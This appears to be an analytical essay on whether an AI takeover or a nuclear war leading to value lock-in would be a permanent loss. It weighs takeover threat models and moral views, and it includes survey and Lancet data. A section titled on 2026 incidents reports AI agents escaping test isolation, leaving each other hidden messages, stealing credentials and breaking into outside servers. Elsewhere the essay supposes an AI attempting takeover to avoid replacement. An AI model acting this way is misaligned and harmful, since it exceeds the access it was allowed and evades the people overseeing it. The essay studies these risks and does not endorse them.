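Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, make a bleaker case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans, to kill everyone because keeping people alive would not be the most efficient way to achieve its goals. If they are right, the takeover would be permanent because nobody would be left to reverse it.

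Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that humanity can't learn to prevent an AI takeover by trial and error. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book, they divide AI development at the point where AI systems become able to kill everyone if they prefer to. Engineers can test their methods safely only before that point, but the methods have to work after it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to deciding whether to make a colleague, Bob, dictator of a country. You could first make Bob the pretend dictator of a town, but he would know that the townspeople could still throw him out, so his good behaviour there would reveal little about what he would do with an army.

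After an AI takeover, the people who might correct the AI systems would have lost the power to do so. NASA had a similar problem in 1982 with Viking 1, a lander on Mars. Engineers had made the lander's software replaceable so that they could fix mistakes. But an update meant to help preserve its ageing battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and the lander could no longer receive a correction.

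In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of the book, Collier objects that this argument depends on AI improving in a sudden leap. Collier thinks we will have more than one try if progress is continuous, even if fast. Many researchers expect several competing AI systems to become more capable and more power-seeking over years, which would give people many chances to catch them. Yudkowsky has replied that his arguments do not need a sudden leap.

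Collier's objection is a good argument against the claim that takeover is practically certain. A system might try early, despite poor odds, if it expected its developers to replace it with one that had different goals, and people could learn a great deal from failed attempts by weaker systems. Although the objection gives reasons to think that people could prevent a takeover, it gives hardly any reason to think that they could reverse a successful one.

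### The contained incidents of 2026

The AI failures of 2026 show how people can recover when they still control the systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that malware uploaded by one Claude model stayed on PyPI, a public library of code, for only about an hour before the library's own security system removed it. In another incident, an internal research model broke into a company's systems, recognized that the company was real, and stopped. When Anthropic reran that model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack, so the fact that it stopped the first time may have been luck.

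OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a more serious case, which began inside the company when AI agents in training and testing found a way to leave each other messages on an internal server that supplied software packages. Many of these agents were supposed to be isolated. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but staff decided they did not need to stop the test. In early July, after the agents' activity had crashed the server, engineers rebuilt it and revoked the credentials the agents had stolen. By July 8 the agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new message board.

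They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and ran their own code on 41 of its production servers. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI finally stopped the test runs in response to a new alert on July 19. It quarantined the main model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) and later called the incident a "warning shot".

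The agents came back after the first clean-up, but could not after people stopped the programs that ran them. For recovery to be impossible, copies of the model would have to be running on computers that people could not find or shut down. Anthropic found that Claude had not copied itself to outside computers in any of the three incidents it first reported. The systems would also need a reason to keep going after the test. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a cybersecurity evaluation, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight.

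To control the world, even a hidden model with lasting goals would also need electricity, chips and repairs that people could not cut off, and a way to defeat or deter a government prepared to shut down whole networks. The incidents are evidence that AI systems can get past a particular set of safeguards, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a system could meet all of these further conditions at once.

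### Partial and contested takeovers

Many attempted takeovers might only partly succeed. AI systems could control one country, or most of the internet, while human governments still held armies and power stations elsewhere. People might then regain control, though with terrible losses. This would be a recoverable loss of control, which Gruetzemacher distinguishes from an irretrievable one.

One reply is that such cases are not takeovers, because the AI systems lack decisive control over the world. That is correct, but the more control the definition requires, the more likely a takeover is to be permanent and the less likely it is to happen. Anyone arguing that takeover is the greater danger will exaggerate it if they combine the probability of takeover under a broad definition with its permanence under a narrow one.

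A partial takeover could also be permanent. MacAskill points out that if defending territory became much easier than attacking it, several powers could each hold their share indefinitely. In that case, humans might keep half the world but never regain the other half.

### Rival AI systems

AI systems with different goals might fight each other, and humans might benefit. The OpenAI agents called themselves a "swarm", but OpenAI found that they were not perfectly coherent. During the break-in, some blocked others' work and ignored requests to pause. Systems with these coordination problems might also struggle to run a government.

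A war between AI systems need not end with humans in charge. If all the rivals are misaligned, people may be caught in the fighting with little influence over who wins. The rivals could also make peace. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that powers with different values could jointly build AI systems to enforce a compromise, so they wouldn't have to trust each other to keep it. They were writing about humans and human institutions, but AI systems might be able to do the same. Rivalry helps humans much more if at least one of the rivals is loyal to them and strong enough to affect the outcome.

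### Drift, breakdown and a change of mind

The AI systems might also fail on their own. A flaw shared by every copy could disable them all at once, and people who had survived with enough tools and knowledge could then start to rebuild as they would after a war. Such a failure offers more hope than gradual drift because it would remove the systems preventing recovery. But it would have to happen before those systems had killed everyone or made the Earth uninhabitable, and widely separated backups running different software would make it less likely.

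Some goals might lead an AI system to give up control. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that an institution could continue until something external stopped it or its own values implied that it should stop. A system whose goal was to finish one task might have no further use for control once the task was done. Nobody knows how common such goals would be, and the system might keep control anyway to prevent anyone from undoing its work.

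Sufficiently thoughtful minds with very different starting values might also come to agree about how to act. Finnveden and colleagues take this possibility seriously because, if it were true, their own claim would hold only for institutions that refused to think about certain questions. A misaligned system that reflected for long enough might then decide to treat humans well, or even return control to them. Relying on this would be reckless, because the system could protect its current goals by avoiding the arguments that might change them.

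### Bargaining and dependence on people

Humans might survive because they were useful to the AI systems, made good trading partners or pets, or were not worth the trouble of killing. Yudkowsky and Soares reject all of these possibilities in their book, though Collier finds some of their replies more convincing than others. But survival on these terms would not be recovery. Humans kept alive because they were useful might live well for a time, but they would have no way to make the AI systems keep their promises once that usefulness ended. How much of the future's value would be lost is a separate question from whether people could regain control.

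People would have real bargaining power only while the AI systems still needed them. Data centres need electricity, cooling and replacement parts, and today human workers run the mines, factories and power stations that supply them. A system that killed those workers before it could replace them would eventually stop working. This dependence is the best reason to doubt that every takeover would be permanent. *AGI and Lock-in* avoids the problem by assuming AGI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, which would include the physical work of keeping itself running.

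Rulers who depend on their subjects' work can still be hard to remove. Occupying armies have often kept factories running with workers who hated them, because each worker had a family to feed and could be punished for striking alone. An AI system could pay people, threaten them, or hide that it was in control. It could also wait to take over until it had enough robots. If it took over earlier, people would have time to organize before the robots were ready, and the third premise would be much weaker than for a takeover by systems that already ran their own power stations and chip factories.

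## Whether the winner of a nuclear war could lock in its values

The technology that could keep misaligned AI systems in power could also keep a human government in power, if the systems obeyed that government. A great-power nuclear war might determine which government gets this technology first. The war could then do permanent harm without ending civilization, because survivors might rebuild every city and power station but live under a regime they could never remove.

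Nick Beckstead made an early version of this argument in GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015). He was answering people who thought that only extinction could change humanity's long-run prospects, because civilization would recover from anything less. Beckstead guessed that civilization would probably recover from a catastrophe that killed hundreds of millions of people. But he thought such catastrophes were so much more likely than extinction that, leaving AI aside, they threatened the long-run future about as much. He worried, among other things, that a catastrophe might hit open societies hardest and leave authoritarian ones comparatively stronger.

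### Shulman's argument

Carl Shulman agreed with Beckstead at the time, and later made a more specific case in a debate with Grilo, who had calculated a tiny extinction risk. Like Grilo, Shulman considers direct extinction very unlikely, and he thinks Ord's estimate was too high. But he believes most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons is indirect, because a war could make other disasters more likely, including a permanent tyranny.

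Shulman's main example is a war between Russia and NATO. The argument has four steps:

1. The war destroys most of the NATO countries' economic power, along with their chip supply chains.
2. China, which has stayed out of the fighting, dominates the world.
3. AGI is near, and China develops it before any rival can recover.
4. China's ruler uses AGI to make one person's values permanent.

Shulman claimed that such a war would make a big difference to the chance of all this happening, not that it would probably happen. The argument does not depend on a severe nuclear winter. A mild one makes it stronger, because more of the surviving power's economy would keep working. China would not have to defeat anyone, since the country that gains most from a nuclear war may be one that did not fight in it.

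The fourth step matters so much because AGI could make the world extremely rich. Giving billions of people good lives would then take very little away from a ruler's own projects, but a dictator could choose not to do it. In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that groups with different aims might be able to make deals that gave each of them about 99% of what it wanted. People can make such deals only if they have some bargaining power.

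Shulman also expects a war to damage international cooperation. Governments that had just bombed each other's cities would find it hard to agree on limits for AI, so the survivors might race to build it. How much harm such a race would do is very uncertain. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* suggests that a future that began with a race to AGI might be anywhere from 10% to 1,000% worse than one that followed a slow and cautious path.

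A war might also lead governments to release other weapons. GiveWell notes that the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of researchers in a secret biological weapons programme. Shulman thinks an all-out war would make a state far more likely to release such a hidden arsenal, and would weaken everyone's defences against it. Grilo asked for evidence, but Shulman gave none. The Soviet programme shows that a government can build such an arsenal in secret, but not that it would use one.

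### Which values would return

Shulman thinks some of the best features of modern liberal democracy are partly due to luck, so a civilization that had to start again might not get them back. MacAskill, who has developed this point furthest, told 80,000 Hours that even without a nuclear winter, a nuclear war could wipe out most of the world's liberal democracies. He guessed that the chance of liberal democracy becoming the main form of government again was "on the order of 50/50". Since he thinks AGI is much more likely to go well if a liberal democracy develops it, he finds it quite plausible that the values of the civilization that recovers matter more than the risk of extinction.

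MacAskill's main historical evidence is the abolition of slavery. The Netherlands was in some ways the first modern economy, but petitions against slavery there got almost no signatures. MacAskill concludes that the world could have reached today's technology with slavery still widespread. If he is right, people who rebuilt modern industry would not necessarily rebuild the laws and customs that now go with it. He also imagines ancient Rome developing perfectly obedient AGI, and says he would still worry about what Nero or Caligula would do with it.

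In Forethought's *Better Futures*, a 2025 series of essays, MacAskill adds that survivors of such a catastrophe would probably be less cooperative, less trusting and less open to new moral ideas. They might also learn from it, but he expects this benefit to be limited. He points out that after COVID-19 the world was not much better prepared for another pandemic, and vaccines had become more politically divisive.

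Some evidence suggests otherwise. A comment on Beckstead's essay notes that after the Black Death, surviving peasants in Western Europe could demand higher wages, and serfdom declined. OscarD (2026), in *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, argues that communities whose members cooperate may survive a collapse better than ruthless loners do. OscarD warns that people in every age tend to think their values are unusually good, as the Romans probably did. OscarD thinks the evidence for moral progress outweighs this doubt, but expects values after a collapse to be about as good as today's.

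### Lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, written for Forethought, explains how a temporary advantage could become permanent. Suppose the leaders of a world government are very likely to stay in power for 10 years. They could use that time to make it very likely they stay for another 20, and then use those 20 to secure 40 more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

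If each stage is twice as long as the one before, a regime needs only 17 stages to last 1.3 million years. With a 95% chance of getting through each stage, it would have a 42% chance of getting through all 17. That figure would be 84% if the chance at each stage were 99%, and about 2% if it were 80%.

Rulers have always used power to get more power, and most eventually lost it. In *What the Future Holds*, Caplan observes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. MacAskill replies that new technology could remove many of the usual causes of change. Besides using AI systems to enforce a constitution, rulers might be able to extend their lives indefinitely. They could choose the preferences of new AI systems, and perhaps of children, so that nearly everyone sincerely supported the regime. People might even alter their minds to make a political or religious belief unshakeable.

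Most of these methods require very advanced technology, so a victor would probably have to get AGI before its initial hold on power weakened. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of the essay, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion beginning within ten years at more than one in three. In such an explosion, AI would rapidly speed up its own improvement, and MacAskill argues that even a small lead could soon become decisive.

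A reader of the summary objected that several powers with conflicting values might fight and evolve indefinitely, like competing species, without ever settling anything. This is more likely if the war leaves several strong powers than if it leaves only one. But rival powers could also reach a permanent stalemate if defence became easy enough, as in a partial AI takeover.

MacAskill expects events this century to reduce the variance in the value of the future, or how widely the possible outcomes are spread, by about a third. He attributes most of this reduction to causes other than human extinction or AI takeover, so those other causes would account for more than a sixth of today's variance.

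MacAskill's estimate covers peaceful causes as well as war, and a good constitution that lasted forever would reduce the variance just as a permanent tyranny would, so the estimate is not a one-in-three chance of permanent tyranny. The future would still be mostly open. If we scored possible futures out of 100 and their standard deviation (their typical distance from the average) was 30 points, cutting the variance by a third would lower the standard deviation only to about 24.5 points. MacAskill presents the one-third figure as his own view and gives no calculation for it.

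MacAskill also draws a parallel with AI takeover, after which the AI systems would probably build their own civilization. Anyone who thinks a takeover would be bad in the long run must believe that this civilization would be worse than a human one. He sees no good reason to make that judgement while refusing to compare a future led by the United States with one led by China.

### Grilo's objections

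Grilo accepted that the effects of war on values might be important but was not persuaded that they were likely. There is very little research on how much it would matter whether a democracy or an autocracy developed AGI, or on how likely lock-in is. Shulman's own paper, *AGI and Lock-in*, mostly leaves open how likely lock-in is. Grilo would not be surprised if the chance that a nuclear war leads to an AI lock-in this century was below 1 in 100 million.

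Shulman agreed that academic journals had published little on the subject, but said his own views went beyond the paper's claims. He said he did not consider lock-in a remote possibility if the Chinese Communist Party led the development of AGI, though he did not estimate a probability.

Grilo's figure looks far too low by Grilo's own assumptions. If Grilo's yearly rate for nuclear attacks held from 2026 to 2100, the chance of at least one would be about 63%. Grilo also used forecasts of an 11% chance that a nuclear war, once begun, would involve more than 1,000 detonations. Multiplying these gives roughly a 7% chance of a war that large. For the risk of lock-in to stay below 1 in 100 million, lock-in would have to follow fewer than one in seven million of those wars. Assuming that lock-in is so unlikely is far too confident, as is Grilo's extinction estimate.

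Grilo also guessed that most of the risk of permanent global totalitarianism does not involve a major catastrophe. As evidence, Grilo cited a Metaculus forecast that an "AI dystopia" by 2050 is about five times as likely as a "paperclipalypse", in which misaligned AI destroys humanity. That forecast compares two outcomes of AI development and does not show how likely a war would be to come first.

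Still, the guess is plausible because great-power nuclear war is unlikely. It is also compatible with Shulman's argument. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of war is 10%, and that the chance of permanent tyranny is 20% if there is a war and 10% if there isn't. About 82% of the total risk of tyranny would then come from cases without a war, even though a war would double the risk.

Grilo's broadest complaint was that people debating existential risk begin with a danger they can study, such as famine. When research shows that the danger is smaller than they thought, they start to emphasize something more obscure, such as a war's effect on the values of AGI. Grilo called this "regression to the inscrutable".

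The warning is fair, because an argument that nobody can test is easy to keep believing. But Beckstead and Shulman did not turn to lock-in because a famine argument had failed. Beckstead published his argument in 2015, about nine years before Grilo's estimate, and Shulman says he has long argued that people should not focus on nuclear war as a direct extinction risk.

Grilo and Shulman disagree much less about what to do. Grilo thinks anyone worried about lock-in should work on it directly, by influencing AI development. He would find it suspicious if the best ways to prevent the immediate harm of a war were also the best ways to prevent lock-in. Shulman would have spent less than 1% as much on nuclear risk as on AI. He would make an exception for an unusually effective way of preventing nuclear war, but thinks these are extremely scarce.

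### Neutral states left in the lead

Shulman's example assumes that China survives the war intact. Grilo suggested that the United States might attack China rather than let it become the leading power. If Russia, NATO and China were all devastated, leadership would pass to countries that had stayed out of the war.

OscarD argues that democracy would do well after a nuclear war because the least damaged regions would probably be Australia, New Zealand and southern South America, which are unusually democratic. OscarD chose these regions partly by asking AI language models, but also cites a study that found Australia, New Zealand and three smaller island nations most resilient to a loss of sunlight. The Xia famine study points to the same regions.

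Even so, the best-fed countries might not be the ones that develop AGI. Australia and New Zealand together have about 33 million people and no advanced chip factories. If the nuclear winter were mild, much larger neutral countries, such as India, Brazil or Indonesia, might overtake them.

OscarD also compiled a list of 74 major civilizations with help from an AI model and found that democracy arose independently in about four of them: ancient Greece, ancient India, the Iroquois in North America and Tlaxcala in what is now Mexico. OscarD calls this weak evidence. Which surviving society industrializes first matters more, and OscarD thinks democracies would have an advantage because inclusive political institutions support long-run growth.

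Lock-in is less likely in this case than in Shulman's example, because no single country would be both dominant and close to AGI. But Denkenberger commented that the world might become more vulnerable to global totalitarianism. Even a temporary decline in values could do lasting damage if someone built AGI before values recovered.

### A cheap victory

The danger of lock-in would be greatest if one side won a nuclear war quickly and suffered little damage. It might destroy most of the enemy's weapons in a first strike, or the enemy might surrender after a few explosions. The winner would still have its laboratories, data centres and army, and its main rival could no longer stop it.

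The winning government would also have strong motives to tighten its control. It would want to prevent revenge, and the surest way might be to watch the defeated population closely and forbid anyone else to build AGI. MacAskill argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* that leaders might set up surveillance for good reasons, such as preventing terrorists from making biological weapons, and then use it to stay in power.

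Winning a nuclear war against a major nuclear power would be very hard. Russia and the United States keep some of their missiles on submarines, which a first strike would probably miss. Winning would also be self-defeating unless burning cities produce much less soot than the Rutgers–Colorado group expects. If lower soot estimates are right, people are more likely to survive a nuclear war, but one side is also more likely to be able to win it.

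### A war that delays AGI

The first and third steps of Shulman's argument are in tension. A war that destroyed the NATO countries' part of the chip industry would weaken China's rivals but also make AGI harder to build. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Losing ASML would hold back everyone who depended on its machines or the chips made with them.

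The winner's ability to lock in its values may depend on how close AGI was when the war began. If AGI was a year away, the surviving power might finish building it with chips already in its data centres. But it might first have to rebuild the chip supply chain if AGI was 20 years away, and that would give other countries time to catch up.

A delay could also give better governments time to return. Suppose a dictatorship dominates the world after a war, and it takes an average of *G* years for a better government to replace it and *A* years for someone to build AGI. As in Rodriguez's comparison of the waits for renewed industry and for natural extinction,

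probability that AGI comes first = *G* / (*G* + *A*).

If *G* is 30 years, the probability is 75% when *A* is 10 years, 23% when *A* is 100 years, and 9% when *A* is 300 years. These are only rough estimates, because they assume that the better government would last until AGI arrived. But they suggest that the most dangerous war for lock-in would be one that ruined the democracies and hardly slowed AI development elsewhere.

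Beckstead doubted that delay would make the future safer by giving civilization time to mature. He thought it was very hard to prepare for AGI decades in advance, and that the quality of the people and institutions in charge mattered more. A commenter, Soeren Mindermann, replied that extra time might also improve those people and institutions. Beckstead accepted this, but saw no reason to expect a catastrophe to slow technological progress more than social progress.

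Beckstead also worried that scientists working for an authoritarian regime in a violent world would be more likely to build misaligned AI. A victor that rushed to make its values permanent could lose control of its own AI systems. The war would then have led to an AI takeover, so some of the danger from AI should count as danger from nuclear war.

### A liberal victor, and the example of 1945

How bad a lock-in would be depends on who wins. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) notes that a world ruled by a single dictator could in principle be anything from the worst possible to the best. A liberal victor might do better than a dictator. MacAskill suggests that the writers of the US Constitution may turn out to have shaped the very long-term future, if the United States develops superintelligence first and builds their ideals into AI-run institutions.

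The settlement after the Second World War shows that victory need not lead to tyranny. The United States had the world's only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 but did not use them to conquer the world. It helped rebuild West Germany and Japan as democracies, and ended its occupation of both within ten years. American officials drafted most of Japan's constitution, and Japan then went more than 75 years without amending it. But Japanese voters could have changed it if enough of them had wanted to, so this was not lock-in.

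But the Soviet Union won the same war, and the communist governments it imposed on much of Eastern Europe lasted until 1989. Even the liberal victors gave themselves lasting privileges. The United States, Britain and France, along with the Soviet Union and China, took permanent seats and vetoes on the United Nations Security Council. Those privileges remain more than 80 years later, and nobody can remove them unless all five agree.

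The Americans were also in an unusually good position to be generous. The fighting had left their cities and factories almost untouched, and competition with the Soviet Union gave them a reason to win allies. After a great-power nuclear war, the people of a surviving democracy might be hungry, frightened and under military rule. Even in the Second World War, the United States imprisoned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens. *How to make the future better* lists both the risk that democracies become autocratic and the risk that an existing autocracy comes to dominate after AGI.

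Permanent emergency powers could do great harm even if the government meant well. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a world government that would reduce the chance of extinction from 1% to zero but, by making society more authoritarian, would permanently make the future 5% less valuable. If the freer future has a value of 100 without extinction, the 1% risk lowers its expected value to 99, compared with 95 under the world government.

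A liberal victor could try to leave the big decisions open. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) proposes that the country leading in AI could call a constitutional convention with representatives from every country. They would have a month to agree on rules for a world with AGI, and could adopt a temporary constitution for a year if they needed longer. Each short delay could lead to another, giving people more time to think, just as a dictator might stay in power through a series of short extensions.

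A reader, Jacob Watts, pointed out that the two processes differ because a dictator who wants power has the same motive at every stage, while people who are reflecting may change their minds about whether to continue. Watts added that a series of ever longer temporary constitutions could itself become a gradual lock-in. MacAskill's proposal also relies on a victor willing to share power. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he could not name anyone who had gained power and then hired advisers to help change their own ideology.

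## How much worse a permanent loss is

The fourth premise, that a permanent loss is far worse than a temporary one, depends on what a person thinks is valuable. Two hypothetical cases make it easier to see how. In the first, a great-power nuclear war kills five billion people, and the survivors' descendants recover. In the second, misaligned AI systems take control of the world for good but kill few people. The comparison here is only of how bad each would be if it happened, not how likely it is. Unlike in Parfit's comparison, the permanent outcome is not the one that kills the most people.

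### Adding up every future life

Total utilitarians judge an outcome by the total well-being in it, no matter who has it or when they live. Suppose that without either event, eight billion people would be alive at any time for the next million years, about as long as a typical mammal species lasts. That makes 8,000 trillion years of life. If the war lowers the population by five billion for 1,000 years, it eliminates 5 trillion years of life, or about 0.06% of the total. The takeover would be worse if it destroyed more than 0.06% of the future's value.

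Larger estimates of future life lower the threshold further. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "conservative" figure of at least 10 million billion future lives, about a hundred times as much life as in this example.

The argument assumes that future lives would be worth living on the whole, and it leaves out any well-being the AI systems might have.

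### Counting only people who exist anyway

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, so people who never come into existence lose nothing. If each of the war's five billion victims would otherwise have lived another 40 years, together they lose 200 billion years of life. At the same average, the eight billion people alive today have 320 billion years ahead of them. A takeover that killed nobody would have to make the rest of everyone's life about 62% worse to do as much harm, and the figure would be higher if we also counted the hunger and grief of the war's survivors.

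Some versions of this view also count future people who will exist whatever we do. This changes little because, as Parfit pointed out, whether a particular person is ever born depends on exactly when their parents conceive. A war or a takeover would change where people live and whom they meet, so after a few generations almost no one alive would have existed otherwise.

AGI might greatly extend the lives of people alive today, which would give them more to lose. Suppose they could each live another 1,000 years if neither event happened, but only another 40 after a takeover because the AI systems withheld the life-extending treatment. Eight billion people would then lose 960 years each. The war's survivors would probably also lose 960 years each, because they would die before anyone rebuilt the laboratories, and those killed in the war would lose all 1,000. The war would still be worse for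 people alive today, by the same 200 billion years of life.

Most people who hold a person-affecting view count future misery, because a person who exists and suffers has something to complain about. They could therefore rank the takeover as worse if it led to suffering on a huge scale. Their view is harder to defend when nobody suffers. If everyone alive became infertile but lived happily to old age, the view implies that humanity's end would be a loss only to those who had wanted children or cared about what came after them.

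### Discounting the future

Someone who discounts the future gives less weight to a benefit the later it comes. At a yearly rate *r*, a year of life *t* years from now has a weight of *e*^(−*rt*). Suppose the war lowers the population from eight billion to three billion for *T* years, and the takeover destroys a fixed share of each year's value, starting immediately. The two are equally bad when

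share destroyed by the takeover = (5/8) × (1 − *e*^(−*rT*)).

| Discount rate per year | Break-even share if the war's effects last 100 years | If they last 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.6% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 40% |
| 1% | 40% | 62% |
| 3% | 59% | 62% |

At high discount rates, the takeover is worse than the war only if it destroys most of the value of human life, and does so quickly. If people lived well for 50 years under AI control and everything of value then disappeared, the war would be more than twice as bad as the takeover at a 3% discount rate.

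Few philosophers accept discounting lives at 3% a year. It implies that one death today is as bad as about 3.3 million deaths 500 years from now, merely because of the date. A better reason to discount is that humanity might not be around to enjoy the future. The economist Nicholas Stern used a rate of 0.1% for roughly this reason in his 2006 review of climate change for the British government. But using a constant rate implies that the danger never falls. If humanity could survive a dangerous century and then be much safer, the distant future would regain most of its weight.

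### Culture, and duties to the living

People who value culture could consider either the war or the takeover worse. Recovery from the war would bring back industry and good prospects, but not what was destroyed. Survivors in Argentina could found new universities, but they could not replace the paintings in the Hermitage or bring back everyday life in Shanghai. A takeover might leave every museum and language intact, so people who value culture as an inheritance to preserve have reason to think the war worse. Others value culture as a project in which each generation decides what to do next, and a takeover would end that project even if people still held concerts.

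Many people also think they owe more to the living than to people who might exist in a thousand years. A government that accepted five billion deaths to prevent a nearly bloodless takeover would have failed most of the people it was supposed to protect. But duties to the living include respecting their freedom. People whom AI systems kept comfortable would have a complaint similar to that of a slave with a kind master, and so would their children. Counting years of life leaves out that wrong. Even so, only someone with an unusually strong attachment to self-government would prefer the five billion deaths.

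Laypeople seem to mix these concerns. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people why extinction would be bad. The reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died.

Someone unsure which moral view is right can't just average them by probability, because the view with the largest numbers would dominate the result, however doubtful it was. In the million-year example, a takeover that destroyed everything of value would mean the loss of 8,000 trillion years of life. A person who thought total utilitarianism only 1% likely to be true would still count 80 trillion of those years, 400 times the 200 billion that the war's victims lose. Some philosophers suggest instead giving each moral view votes in proportion to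 its probability, so that a view with 1% of the votes would rarely determine the decision.

### What people think when asked

Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested Parfit's prediction about which gap most people would find larger. In their main experiments, participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. The researchers chose 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the gap between the first two outcomes or the last two was greater. The researchers counted those who chose the second gap as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

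The researchers varied the wording to find out why people answered as they did. One version replaced humans with zebras, and in another the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them. A third reminded participants that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and have a long future. The last described that future as very long and better than today "in every conceivable way".

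| Version | British public (1,251 people) | American public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People working to reduce existential risk, or committed to it (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The percentages leave out participants who did not give the expected ranking, who were 17% of the British participants but 34% of the Oxford students in the plain version. The American result for sterility does not differ significantly from the result for the plain version.

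Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the victims and neglect the long term. The reminder more than doubled the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad in both national samples, which is good evidence of neglect. But half of the British participants and most of the Americans still found the first gap larger after reading it, so many of them may simply disagree with Parfit. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, which the researchers take as a hint that careful thought leads people towards Parfit's answer. This is weak evidence, because people who enjoy such puzzles may also have unusual moral views.

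Participants gave a permanent loss much more weight in the last version, where they knew that the lost future would have been excellent. This increase matters more for AI takeover, but none of the experiments described a future in which humans survived without control. The results therefore do not show how people would rank an AI takeover against a nuclear war.

People can also think extinction is bad without making its prevention a top priority. Schubert and colleagues found that 78% of a separate sample of 183 Americans called extinction bad. In the three surveys by Coleman and colleagues, two American and one Chinese, 66% to 70% did. One of the American groups ranked reducing extinction risk sixth out of eight public priorities, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

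Coleman and colleagues then asked a new group of 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be to deserve the highest priority. Half of them first answered the same question about a danger to a city of one million people. Answering the city question first lowered the median answer for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but it did not change how participants divided resources between extinction and other problems. Participants do not seem to have been multiplying the probability of a disaster by the size of the loss.

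### The Lancet Commission's measure

In October 2026, a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* compared 17 threats to health and put only two in its top category, for threats that could cause human extinction by 2100. The two were nuclear conflict, with the famine that would follow, and malicious AI (Dockrill, 2026, *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*). The Commission considered both unlikely.

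Its unit was the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* explains that the Commission estimated the expected DALYs that policy could prevent from 2025 to 2100, meaning the difference between a plausible best and a plausible worst scenario for each threat. COVID-19 cost about 500 million DALYs, according to Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*

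凤凰网's *《柳叶刀》警告 ：AI比核武器更可能毁灭人类* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports totals of about 10.4 billion DALYs for malicious AI and 9.35 billion for nuclear conflict, with 133 million nuclear deaths. These are presumably averages over futures with and without a war. The totals measure years of healthy life lost, not the chance of extinction, so they don't support the headline's claim that AI is more likely than nuclear weapons to destroy humanity. Obesity's total is 23.1 billion, more than the other two combined.

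The Commission's measure stops counting at 2100, so it can't show that a loss is permanent. Suppose a nuclear war in 2070 kills five billion people. The survivors might rebuild by 2400, or they might never rebuild. The world could look exactly the same in 2100 either way, so the measure would give both outcomes the same score.

A later end date would not solve the problem, because people who are never born lose no DALYs. Dockrill reports that more education would lower the forecast burden partly by slowing population growth. By the same arithmetic, a world without people would have no disease burden. The Commission put extinction in a separate category, outside its main measure.

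The measure would also miss most of what is bad about a takeover. If each person killed lost 40 years of life, the war would cause 200 billion DALYs, close to the 246 billion that the Commission forecasts for all disease and injury from 2025 to 2100. A takeover that killed ten million people would cause 0.4 billion. Even if that takeover were certain to happen, it would fall below the one billion DALYs that the Commission used as its threshold for a major catastrophic threat.

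The Commission did not assess AI takeover. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) distinguishes people using powerful AI as a weapon from people losing control of it, and the Commission studied the first. *Nuclear conflict, malicious AI use could threaten humanity's survival by 2100* (2026) describes the AI threat the Commission studied as AI-enabled biological weapons. People who survived an attack with such weapons could rebuild, much as they could after a nuclear war.

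### Whether AI systems would keep people alive

The takeover in the fixed pair kills few people, but a real one might kill many. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive on average, with about a 25% chance of killing everyone. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

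Most of the extinction risk in this estimate comes from industrial growth. AI systems that cared nothing for people might boil the oceans with waste heat or take the Earth apart for materials, killing people as a side effect. But Greenblatt expects that sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and would take well under a billionth of the resources the AI systems could eventually use.

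A very slight reason to spare people might therefore be enough. The AI systems might have picked up some concern for humans in training, or they might expect a reward from someone else who cared about humans, such as an alien civilization they met later. Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a slight motive at about 85%. In 15% to 20% of those cases the motive would not be enough, perhaps because the systems were impatient or because rivals were racing each other. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that such a motive would exist and save people from the expansion.

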